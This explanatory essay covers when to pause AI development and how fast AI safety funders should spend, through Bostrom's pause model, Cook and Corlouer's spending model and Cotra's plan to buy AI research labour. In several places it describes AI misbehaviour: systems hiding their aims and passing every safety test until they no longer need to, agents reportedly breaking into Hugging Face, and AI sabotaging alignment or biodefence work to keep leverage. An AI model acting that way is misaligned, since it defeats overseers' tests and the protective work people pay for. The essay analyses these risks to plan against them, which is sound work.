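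One contributor to the discussion of *A note about differential technological development* treats the time before AGI as a "serial budget". Each advance in AI capabilities uses up part of the budget but gives researchers a more informative system to study. For interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, the best time to pause would be at the capability level where researchers learn the most relative to the time used to reach it. This combines Christiano's point with the serial one, since researchers can learn more from later systems but have fewer years left to apply what they learn.

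Kokotajlo thinks a large part of alignment work must be done in sequence. Rodriguez asked him why developers couldn't correct faults within a month or two, as OpenAI might after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He replied that some failures are hidden. A misaligned system that understands its situation may behave well until it no longer needs to, so researchers can't rely on quick tests to check whether a correction worked. Developers may also change their basic methods several times before they reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and may have to stop and repeat training runs each time.

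He expects a few months to be too little, and says even a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone. He finds a solution more plausible if trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, join them for the last few years. The AI researchers could shorten serial steps as well as parallel ones, though experiments and long training runs would still take time.

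### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models how long to wait before launching superintelligence. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who exist now but not those of people who might exist later. Bostrom argues that without superintelligence, everyone alive will die anyway, at a rate of about 170,000 people a day. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

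He assumes that the average person has 40 years left and that, after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people longer lives on average when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent.

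Waiting is a third choice, because safety research can lower the risk first. The model uses these quantities:

- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5 percent.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- *p*₀ is the risk of catastrophe if people launch today.
- *r* is the speed at which safety work lowers that risk. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*).

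The launch time that gives existing people the longest expected lives is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105, the expression is about 2.68, and the best delay is 9.4 years. The table shows other delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

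| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10 percent | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate or slow pace. If it falls very fast, a short delay gives most of the benefit, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting achieves little. Other assumptions change the length of the best delay but not this pattern. Discounting later years of life by 3 percent a year raises the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years, and adding an aversion to gambling with one's remaining life raises it to 8.4.

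The person-affecting premise matters much more. In the 9.4-year case, people would launch when the risk of killing everyone had fallen to about 19 percent. Another year of research would lower the risk by roughly two more percentage points, but existing people would lose slightly more from ordinary deaths during that year than they would gain from the lower risk.

If only humanity's survival matters, and the only drawback of delay is a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction (the Stern Review's rate), the same method gives a delay of about 38 years and a launch risk below 1 percent. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best when future generations count, and he leaves that view for later work. A funder concerned mainly with humanity's long-term future therefore can't use the table as a guide.

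A more detailed version divides the wait into the years before AGI exists and a deliberate pause afterwards. Before AGI, researchers can study only weaker systems, but during the pause they can test AGI itself and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects rapid progress early in the pause, followed by diminishing returns.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work lowers the risk by 5 percent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the yearly rate of reduction is 70 percent for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. If the risk today is 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, the combined length of the two fastest periods. If people could also control when AGI arrives, the best policy in the model would be to build it immediately and then take the same pause, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor,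 slow to berth".

The rates he assumes largely determine the result. The five early years remove 23 percent of the risk, and the 1.3-year pause removes 48 percent of what remains. Safety work during the pause therefore lowers the risk about ten times as fast as work in the early years, which happens to match the figure in the comment attributed to Christiano. Both figures are judgements about how useful the finished system will be to researchers, not measurements. Even after the pause, the risk at launch in this scenario would be about 20 percent.

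Bostrom also adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing catastrophe. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The hidden failures Kokotajlo describes are a serious problem for this plan, since a system that conceals its aims could pass every test.

A pause also requires someone who can carry it out. A leading company could use up its lead on extra safety work, but Bostrom notes that current leads are only a few months, shorter than many of the pauses in his model. A government could impose a longer pause, but with a greater risk that it would last longer than needed or push the work elsewhere. A pause that comes too early may also make people less willing to accept one when it would help most. For these reasons, he says the model doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

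### A decade of slower development

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo's team at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a much longer delay. The United States and China would agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, and other countries with large AI programmes or a role in making chips would join later. AI research would continue at a more ordinary pace, and companies would publish how they train their models. In the mid-2030s, companies would pause at systems that outperform the best human experts. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040, or later if researchers still hadn't solved alignment.

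The plan tries to address the overhang from a long pause. Data centres would multiply during the decade, so if the agreement collapsed, companies could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. The parties would therefore arrange in advance to destroy the data centres built since the agreement if the agreement broke down. Each side would monitor the other's computing power, about 99 percent of which sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it happens.

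The table suggests that Plan A is closer to Bostrom's advice than it looks. With a starting risk of 50 to 80 percent that falls by a tenth each year, existing people do best by waiting 9 to 14 years. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn against people under current conditions. That isn't quite the same as everyone dying, but a person with similar fears who expects moderate safety progress could accept Bostrom's premise and still want to wait a decade. If the risk fell by half each year, four or five years would be enough. The main disagreement is over how fast safety improves once researchers have very capable systems to study and to help them.

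About 620 million people would die during a decade's delay, at 170,000 deaths a day. On Bostrom's premise, a successful early launch might have saved many of them. Under Plan A, however, people would have expert-level AI for several of those years and might use it to develop new medicines. Bostrom doubts that death rates would fall quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and time to reach large numbers of people. If death rates did fall, a longer wait would be optimal in his model.

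People who argue about delay also disagree about how quickly AI will change society. Cotra says that those who worry about existential risk often expect AI to overturn society within a few years or even months, and would like to stretch that to perhaps ten years. Those who want faster AI tend to expect the change to take 50 or 100 years, and would like to shorten it to 35. Under Plan A, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8 percent of Americans are still in paid work by the mid-2030s. Many people in the second group would regard that as wildly fast.

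## A model of how fast funders should spend

Funders don't know when AGI will arrive, so they need a yearly spending rate that does well across many possible dates. In October 2022, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer published a model of this problem for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on worst-case outcomes from advanced AI. They concluded that AI safety funders as a group should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3 percent.

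The model treats all the money meant for AI safety as one fund with a single manager. The manager pays for research and for influence over how AI is developed, and invests whatever is left. Research here includes knowledge, skilled people and safe AI models. Influence ranges from personal contacts to laws.

### The equations

Let *M* be the fund's money in millions of dollars, *R* its stock of research and *I* its stock of influence. The manager spends *x* a year on research and *y* a year on influence. With the essay's best guesses filled in, the three stocks change each year as follows:

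- Money: *dM*/*dt* = *rM* − *x* − *y*
- Research: *dR*/*dt* = *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*
- Influence: *dI*/*dt* = *c* · *y*^0.2 · *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*

Money grows at the rate *r* and shrinks as funders spend it. Cook and Corlouer start *r* at 20 percent because they estimated that the wealth of effective altruist donors had grown by about 21 percent a year since 2015. Much of that growth came from new donors, so they let *r* fall towards 8.5 percent, the historical return on American shares.

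Research spending has diminishing returns because its exponent is 0.3. Doubling the spending in a year produces 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as much new research. Over the same year, 3 percent of existing research goes out of date. The full equation also multiplies *x*^0.3 by a power of *R*, to account for research becoming cheaper or more expensive as it accumulates. Cook and Corlouer were unsure which effect is larger, so they set the exponent on *R* to zero, which removes the term.

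Doubling spending on influence produces only about 1.15 times as much new influence. Under the other terms, a group gains influence more easily if it already has some, influence becomes more expensive as competitors arrive (the factor *c*), and it fades quickly.

Research and influence combine into a single number called preparedness:

*S* = (0.6*R*^*ρ* + 0.4*I*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

The value of *ρ* determines how well one can replace the other. At *ρ* = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and at very negative values whichever is scarcer limits the total. The essay uses 0.3, on the view that the problem is mainly technical but that nobody can solve it in practice without influencing AI developers.

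If AGI arrives when preparedness is *S*, the chance that it goes well is

*Q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. *S*₀ is the level of preparedness that gives a 50 percent chance, and *l* sets the curve's steepness. Extra preparedness raises the chance most in the middle of the curve and little near the bottom or top.

The manager chooses the spending schedule that makes this sum as large as possible:

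*U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*) · *p*(*t*) · e^(−*dt*) *dt*

For each possible arrival date, the formula multiplies the chance that AGI goes well by the probability *p* that it arrives then, and applies a discount. It then adds up the results for all dates. The user supplies two points on the probability curve, such as a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2040 and 75 percent by 2060, and the model fits a log-normal distribution through them. This distribution has a long tail of late dates, with very little probability in the first few years. The discount rate *d* is 2 percent a year, mainly to account for the risk of other catastrophes that would make the work useless. At that rate, success in 2100 counts for 21 percent as much as success in 2022.

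### One year of spending

Suppose the fund starts the year with $4 billion, the amount the essay assumes, and spends $240 million on research and $240 million on influence. That is 12 percent of its capital. Suppose it already has 25 units of research and 8 units of influence. These two stocks are invented for the example, but the other numbers come from the essay, including a 10 percent chance that AGI would go well if it arrived now. Treating the year as a single step gives:

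1. The fund grows by 20 percent to $4.8 billion and pays out $480 million, so it ends the year with $4.32 billion.
2. Research gains 240^0.3, or about 5.2 units, and loses 0.75, ending at 29.4.
3. Influence gains about 3.4 units, with *c* at its 2022 value of 0.6, and loses 2, ending at about 9.4.
4. Preparedness rises from 16.6 to 19.5. With *l* at 0.1, the chance that AGI goes well rises from 10 percent to 12.9 percent.

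If the manager had spent nothing, the existing research and influence would have lost some of their value and the chance would have fallen to about 8.5 percent. The $480 million therefore made a difference of 4.4 percentage points. Spending twice as much would have added only one more point and left the fund with $3.84 billion at the end of the year.

The best schedule balances these gains against what the remaining money could do later. No simple formula gives this schedule, so Cook and Corlouer had a computer search for good ones. They used optimal control, a branch of mathematics for planning decisions over time.

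### The recommended rates

They varied the date by which AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving and the difficulty of making it go well. If AGI had arrived in 2022, its chance of going well would have been 25 percent in the easy case, 10 percent in the medium case and 4 percent in the hard case. The hard case also has a flatter curve, which makes progress slower.

The first figure in each cell below is the average share of capital to spend per year from 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is the improvement over spending 4 percent a year indefinitely, half on research and half on influence.

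| Difficulty | 50% chance of AGI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5% (2%) |

All these figures are approximate. The essay gives the spending rate for the hard 2050 case as both 5 and 6.5 percent, and the improvement in the medium 2040 case as both 15 and about 30 percent. The improvements are relative, so a 15 percent improvement would raise a 20 percent chance of success to 23 percent.

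An earlier expected date for AGI raises the spending rate in every row, but the effect of difficulty depends on the date. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is likely by 2030, and slower spending if it is likely only by 2040 or 2050. The S-shaped curve may explain this, because in the hard case the first units of preparedness hardly change the chance of success, and the manager needs many of them to reach the steep part of the curve. When time is short, the manager can get there only by spending heavily at once, whereas with decades available, the manager can let the fund grow first.

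The size of the fund matters for the same reason. A manager with ten times the money should spend a much larger share each year because they can reach the steep part of the curve, while one with a tenth of the money should save.

Cook and Corlouer also tested a simpler policy of spending only what the fund earns, so that its value stays constant. The best schedules generally did only 5 to 15 percent better. With returns near 20 percent at the start, even the simpler policy would have meant spending far more than 3 percent.

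They also asked whether someone who expects AGI soon should save for the less likely case that it comes late. This was rarely the best choice. It was best only when the current chance of success was low, the fund could reach steep gains within a few decades, the discount rate was low, and influence was unimportant or stayed affordable.

### Why a warning raised early spending

The main results assume that AGI arrives without warning. In another version, the manager hears a "fire alarm", a signal shortly before AGI arrives that gives the exact date. When the manager had six months' warning and spent a tenth of the fund in that time, the discounted chance of success was 36 percent higher than with no warning. With a year's warning and a fifth of the fund spent, it was 56 percent higher.

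A reliable alarm raised the best rate of spending before it sounded, even though the manager could wait for it and then spend. One reason is that early work makes late work more productive. In this version, doubling the research that exists when the alarm sounds increases the output of last-minute research by about 23 percent, because the few people able to help can build on the earlier work. The other reason is likely that a burst of final spending, like a larger fund, brings the steep part of the S-shaped curve closer, which makes preparation before the alarm worth more.

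The result also depends on the pessimistic assumption that doubling research spending after the alarm increases output by only 3.5 percent. Cook and Corlouer expected panic and poor coordination, and thought the most useful work might happen in highly secure laboratories closed to outsiders. They also suspected that people who believe AGI is near would care less about pay. On the other hand, researchers would know what AGI looked like, and many people would be willing to work harder. If these advantages are larger than Cook and Corlouer thought, saving would look better than it does here.

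The economist Philip Trammell found an error in this part of the model. Its estimate of how well last-minute spending works depends on the unit used to count money, which it shouldn't. For example, if $100 million is spent on research, the exponent is 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. When money is counted in millions, spending before the alarm produces roughly three times as much as spending after it (100^0.3 is about 4.0, and 100^0.05 is about 1.3). When money is counted in billions, spending after the alarm appears to produce more (0.1^0.3 is about 0.5, and 0.1^0.05 is about 0.9).

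Cook replied that the main results are unaffected because they include no spending after an alarm, and that counting in millions probably avoids the reversal. He planned to use the same exponent before and after the alarm and multiply the later output by a constant, which would remove the problem. He later called the original method "subtly problematic" and said he hadn't calculated corrected results. The 36 and 56 percent figures are therefore less reliable than the rest. He also accepted that if funders will have many good ways to spend money after an alarm, the spending rates in the main results are probably too high.

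### Building capacity and using it up

The main model puts training a researcher and testing this year's AI systems into the same stock, but a second model in the essay separates them. One stock holds things that grow, such as skills, people, trust and money. The manager can draw on it to produce direct work, such as safety measures for current systems or favours from policymakers. This direct work loses half its value in about 17 months.

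If AGI is most likely around 2040 or 2050, the manager should at first use no more than about 3 percent of capacity a year on direct work. If it is most likely around 2030, the figure is 5 to 10 percent. Direct work peaks after the most likely arrival date, which seems too late. The peak is late because capacity in this model initially grows at 40 percent a year, faster than the discounted probability of AGI declines after its peak. The late peak is therefore less credible if a movement is unlikely to grow that fast.

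The two models are compatible. A foundation could spend 12 percent of its money a year, mostly on training people and building organisations. This would count as fast spending in the first model and largely as saving in the second.

### Why other models recommend slower spending

In an earlier model by Michael Dickens, in which too little research before AGI means extinction, the best spending rate never exceeds 5 percent a year. The manager chooses a spending level once per decade. If AGI is expected around 2050, spending peaks at about 3 percent a year. If it is expected within a decade, the manager spends 5 percent a year during that decade and 1 or 2 percent afterwards. If the median date is 100 years away, the manager spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year.

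Part of the difference comes from how the models value leftover money. Dickens lets the manager enjoy it after friendly AGI arrives, so money for safety has a competing use. Cook and Corlouer count only the chance that AGI goes well, so leftover money has no value in their model. When Dickens also gave it no value in an earlier draft, the best plan spent a much larger share of the fund each decade, sometimes all of it.

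Dickens also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so starting late loses little research. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3, spending $40 million a year for ten years produces about 30 units of research, ignoring what goes out of date. Investing $400 million for ten years at 8.5 percent and then spending all $904 million in one year produces fewer than 8. Dickens's model also has no stock of influence, so nothing becomes more expensive while the manager waits. Dickens didn't place much trust in the exact rates, and thought it more likely than not that funders concerned with the long-term future were spending too slowly.

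The case for much longer waits comes from work on patient philanthropy, much of it by Trammell. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, starts from the case of a single funder with no deadline, for whom the best share of the budget to spend each year is

*α* = (*rγ* − *r* + *δ*)/*γ*

Here *r* is the interest rate, *δ* is the discount rate, and *γ* measures how quickly extra spending in the same year loses value. The formula goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey's 1928 work. As Dickens explains in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, funders with a higher discount rate should spend more now. With logarithmic returns, *γ* is 1 and the formula reduces to *α* = *δ*, so a funder who discounts at 2 percent should spend 2 percent a year, whatever the interest rate.

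We can put Cook and Corlouer's numbers into this formula. Their exponent of 0.3 for research corresponds to a *γ* of 0.7. With 8.5 percent interest and a 2 percent discount rate, *α* is negative, which means the funder can always do better by waiting longer. If there is also a 5 percent chance each year that AGI arrives and makes the money useless, the discount rate rises to 7 percent and the best spending rate to about 6.4 percent. With a 10 percent yearly chance, the best rate is 13.5 percent. The comparison is rough, because research lasts in Cook and Corlouer's model, while in the basic formula each year's spending helps only in that year. Still, it suggests that much of the gap between patient philanthropy and their results comes from the prospect of AGI.

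A patient funder's best spending rate also depends on other donors. Trammell considers two funders who support the same cause but discount the future differently. In the simplest equilibrium, where neither gains by changing plans, the impatient funder pays for everything at first, and the patient one spends nothing until that money runs out. If returns are logarithmic, the budgets are equal, and the discount rates are 4 and 1 percent, the patient funder waits between 26 and 27 years. Alone, it would spend 1 percent a year. If the patient funder has only a tenth of the other's budget, it waits about 75 years.

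Trammell argues that this pattern can hold even for human extinction, which people often treat as the clearest reason for a patient funder to act early. Spending now lowers the risk now, which benefits everyone who cares about the future. But if the same money, after earning interest, would buy a larger reduction in a later risk, a patient funder has more reason to wait than an impatient one. This reasoning applies to a danger that continues or returns. If most of the risk comes around the arrival of AGI within a decade, there may be no comparable later risk to save for.

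Long waits bring other problems. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* lists the possibilities that humanity destroys itself before a fund pays out, or that future people are so rich that philanthropy can do little for them. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* objects that recipients could invest the money themselves. If a donor gave $10 billion to poor people today and they invested it at 7 percent a year, they would have $8.68 trillion after a century. That objection is stronger for cash transfers than for AI safety, where a grant usually pays for work instead of adding to someone's savings.

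### Guesses and missing pieces

Cook and Corlouer's model has around 40 inputs. Cook chose the values himself, thinking about each for at least five minutes and sometimes no longer. His ranges are wide. He was 90 percent confident that the fund held between $1 billion and $15 billion, and that the exponent for research was between 0.1 and 0.6, which means that doubling spending increases new research by between 7 and 52 percent. A later simulation that varied most of the inputs together still favoured spending faster than funders were spending at the time.

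Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was its assumption that all safety research comes from the fund, when universities and AI companies also do some. Leaving out their work hardly matters if they do very little, or if they do enough to solve the problem whatever the fund's schedule. The difficult cases are in between, where outside research might replace the fund's work or make it more productive. There is likely to be more outside research the longer AGI takes, so the results for 2050 are less reliable than those for 2030.

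In the model, spending also has no effect on when AGI arrives. This leaves out the extra time the manager would gain from a successful campaign to slow AI development. Cook and Corlouer expected this to matter little for early AGI dates, since they doubted that funders could delay AGI much. The model also leaves out what they call a real possibility, that safety spending could draw attention to AI and speed up its development.

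In the model, returns to spending follow the same curve every year. But in 2022, grantmakers had too few staff to assess proposals and too few projects that could use large sums well. Raising spending from 3 to 12 percent would have meant making four times as many grants. Even if the new projects had fitted the model's assumptions, quadrupling research spending would have produced only about 1.5 times as much new research. A funder could instead raise spending to the higher rate over several years while starting new projects and hiring grantmakers.

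The model also assumes a single manager, but a donor who controls only part of the money has to consider how the others will respond. Trammell thought the assumption might be close enough to the truth for AI safety, but he didn't know. Cook thought it was reasonable because the donors share a goal. Even so, an individual donor can't just adopt the rate that is best for the group. If everyone else is spending 3 percent and the best rate for the group is 12 percent, a donor with a small share of the money may do best to spend nearly all of it at once.

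Finally, the search may not have found the best schedule, because it stops when small changes no longer help, and an entirely different schedule might do better. The possible improvements could therefore be larger than the table shows, and the rates in the table could be too high or too low.

### The reserve that disappeared

To estimate the fund's starting size, Cook and Corlouer first counted about $32.3 billion held by donors in the effective altruism movement. More than half of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose fortune *Forbes* magazine estimated at $17 billion on 6 October 2022. The essay appeared on 24 October. His fortune was gone by the time FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

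The essay had already calculated the discounted chance of success for different amounts of money. It was 0.317 with the full $4 billion assumed for AI safety, 0.219 (31 percent lower) with $2 billion, and 0.386 (22 percent higher) with $6 billion. Losing $2 billion therefore lowers the chance of success more than gaining $2 billion raises it, so a manager should turn down a bet with even odds of either.

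In the main model, the fund earns a positive return every year and shrinks only when the manager spends, but a real fund can lose everything. In Trammell's formula, a 5 percent yearly chance of losing everything has the same effect as a 5 percent yearly chance that AGI makes the money useless. If both risks are present, the best spending rate in the earlier example rises from 6.4 to 13.5 percent. If a donor goes bankrupt, the research they have already paid for remains, and so do the skills of the people who did it, although organisations relying on the next grant may close.

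FTX's charitable fund had granted about $31 million for work on AI risk. If a tenth of its expected $16.6 billion was meant for that work, it had spent 1.9 percent of the AI share. At a 12 percent rate, it would have spent about $200 million. Yet spending faster would not have been a good solution, because FTX had misused its customers' deposits. The more useful lesson is about concentration, since one person held most of the money and most of his wealth depended on one business. Spreading a reserve across several donors and unrelated investments protects against that kind of loss, though not against a general market crash.

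### What has changed since 2022

Cook said that an updated model should assume less funding and earlier AGI dates. Less funding would lower the share that funders should spend each year, while earlier dates would raise it. Assuming less funding may no longer be right, because donors with stakes in AI companies may have become much richer since then.

Expected AGI dates have probably changed the most. In October 2022, forecasts on Metaculus put the chance of AGI at 25 percent by 2030 and 50 percent by 2040, so the middle column of the table was close to the common view. According to Forethought, "short" timelines meant 10 to 20 years before ChatGPT, but by 2025 an expert whose median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045 counted as an example of someone with long timelines. The 2030 column assumed that AGI was about eight years away. In late 2026, a funder who assumed the same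 eight years would have a median date of about 2034, and one who still expected AGI by 2030 would have only half as long.

Expected investment returns are also disputed. The essay assumes that investment growth settles at 8.5 percent a year, while Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* considers total returns of 10 to 100 times plausible and rejects AGI as a deadline for spending. The model also leaves out AI labour, which makes it harder to defend the assumption that late spending achieves little. If a funder could pay AI systems to do safety research in the last year before AGI, doubling the budget might increase output by far more than 3.5 percent.

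## Holding money to buy AI labour at crunch time

In her 80,000 Hours interview, which took place in October 2025 and came out in February 2026, Ajeya Cotra described a plan for funders to buy research from AI systems instead of hiring people. More than 80 percent of Open Philanthropy's grant money was then going to salaries. Cotra thought that within a few years AI might do the work better than most of the people the foundation supported. Most of the money should then go to AI labour, meaning work that AI systems do and the buyer pays for as computing time. The host suggested that the foundation might keep billions of dollars ready for crunch time and spend them very quickly, and Cotra broadly agreed. (Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving, and Cotra has moved to METR, which tests what AI models can do.)

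Holding money to buy AI labour is attractive because that labour can be scaled up quickly. A new researcher needs years of training, while a buyer can start a thousand copies of a trained model on the same day if enough chips are available. If AI labour works as Cotra hopes, doubling the budget could nearly double the output, at least for work that many systems can do in parallel.

### What the AI systems would work on

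Cotra puts alignment first, because the other uses of AI labour depend on having AI systems that are honest and do what people ask. Each generation of systems would help researchers align and control the next. Other systems would look for security holes in power grids and weapons systems and repair them before attackers with similar AI found them. In biodefence, AI could help people detect new diseases, develop treatments and manufacture protective equipment faster. She would also use AI to improve collective decisions, for example by searching for policies that most people like or for terms that the United States and China could both accept.

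She compares this with earlier technologies such as cars, which helped criminals escape but also helped the police chase them. However, society had decades to adjust to cars, and crunch time would be far shorter.

Some of this work can start as soon as AI is good enough to do it, and Cotra says funders shouldn't wait for crunch time. But she expects AI labour to become much more useful at crunch time because the systems will, by definition, be very good at AI research. People could use that skill to work on the systems' own weaknesses, for example by training a model that is better at biodefence or moral philosophy.

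### A window long enough to use

The plan depends on a period when AI is powerful enough to transform safety research but people can still control it. Cotra thinks this period has to last at least six months to a year without a deliberate slowdown, and that people have to notice when it begins. If AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it in days or weeks, the money would still be unspent when the danger arrived.

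Some work would take too long even in a year-long window. Some research would still have to be done one step at a time, diplomats would still have to meet, and governments would have to ratify any agreement. Cotra thinks the slowdown she favours and buying AI labour belong together, since AI systems would do much of the work that the extra time was for.

### Good at AI research but little else

AI might also acquire its abilities in an unhelpful order. Cotra imagines systems that are very good at making AI learn faster but useless for anything else, much as AlphaFold can predict the shapes of proteins but can't reason about the wider world. These systems might eventually find a design that becomes superintelligent very quickly. A funder would then have had months of knowing that crunch time had begun, with no useful AI labour to buy. Or a model might become able to design dangerous viruses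 before any model could reason about medicine and society well enough to plan a defence.

Developers can train AI most easily on tasks where success is quick to check. They can see right away whether a program runs, but have to wait a year to learn whether a year-long plan was good. Cotra noticed this difference when friends who did technical safety research were getting large gains from AI, while it helped her much less with grant decisions and writing.

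Two studies from 2026 show how far apart these kinds of work still are. The more encouraging one is Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which the AI company Anthropic published in August. They asked agents built on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models. These included deception, flattery, leaking private information, seeking power and obeying disguised harmful requests.

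For each kind of behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research and chose a training method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results, so that it couldn't change its story afterwards.
3. A separate AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, such as by copying answers from a stronger model.
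4. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip.
5. A separate program tested the result, and the agent shared its score with the others and tried again.

The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closed. For example, raising a model's test score from 60 to 90 percent closes three-quarters of the gap. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the behaviour. The best methods also helped on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

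The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours. Each had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human proposal for all seven behaviours, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours.

This comparison favours the agents because they could test a method, see its score and improve it, while the people each submitted an idea and never learned how it did. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and because the tests are noisy, some attempts will score well by luck. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the average human proposal closed 20 percent, but the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising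 methods and people refine them.

The check for side effects was weak too. The agents had to avoid damaging the models' general abilities, but the check could miss a fall of up to 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them.

In a smaller trial closer to Cotra's plan, Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours it had closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released, which is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising the same kind of score that the researchers reported, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive heavy further training on other tasks.

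Two other papers support the same conclusion. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced flattery and political bias in language models with little human help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that agents did better than human researchers at finding ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a strong one. Both teams also worked with Anthropic, and both gave their agents a score to improve.

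The results were much worse when there was no such score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resembles what a model was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for chips to answer each question. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference paper.

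They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started with ideas much like the authors' own. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

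The agents also left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. More money would not have improved these papers, because the agents failed to find uses for what they had. This is a concern for anyone planning to spend billions on AI labour.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew they were reading AI-written work, and they may have preferred their own approach. But the same problems appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The result may not hold for newer models, which they plan to test. Before the experiments, most of the coauthors they surveyed wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on engineering problems.

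For now, money can buy a lot of searching for ways to improve a score, but much less judgement about what is worth measuring. Another version of Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which describes the result better. A funder who expects to buy AI labour later therefore has a good reason to pay people now to build reliable tests for dangerous behaviour, because without those tests agents like these would have no score to improve.

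### Work that people can trust

A misaligned AI system might sabotage the work that funders pay for. People usually worry about this in alignment research, but Cotra thinks the risk applies just as much to other protective work. A system that wanted the option of threatening people with a biological weapon would have a reason to do biodefence research badly. One that wanted to hide its aims would have a reason not to help people think more clearly.

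People would therefore have to check the work. Checking everything would lose much of the speed they were paying for, while checking too little could hand power to systems they shouldn't trust. Cotra is fairly optimistic that people can get useful work from early systems by using methods designed for AI that may be uncooperative. If those methods failed, people would have to solve the problem without AI's help, even during a long pause.

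Even honest AI systems could mislead researchers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research contains many tasks that people judge badly. Researchers can't safely release a dangerous system to see whether it causes a disaster, so they have to rely on indirect evidence and decide how much it proves. If training rewards AI for work that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people don't notice.

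One of the rejected papers contained a mistake of this kind. The agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal activity to detect a problem, found that none worked, and concluded that no such method would. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". A similar leap in a safety assessment would be to try six tests for hidden aims, find nothing, and conclude that the system had none. An expert who had spent months on the question caught the agent's error, but there won't be enough such experts to check billions of dollars' worth of research in a few months.

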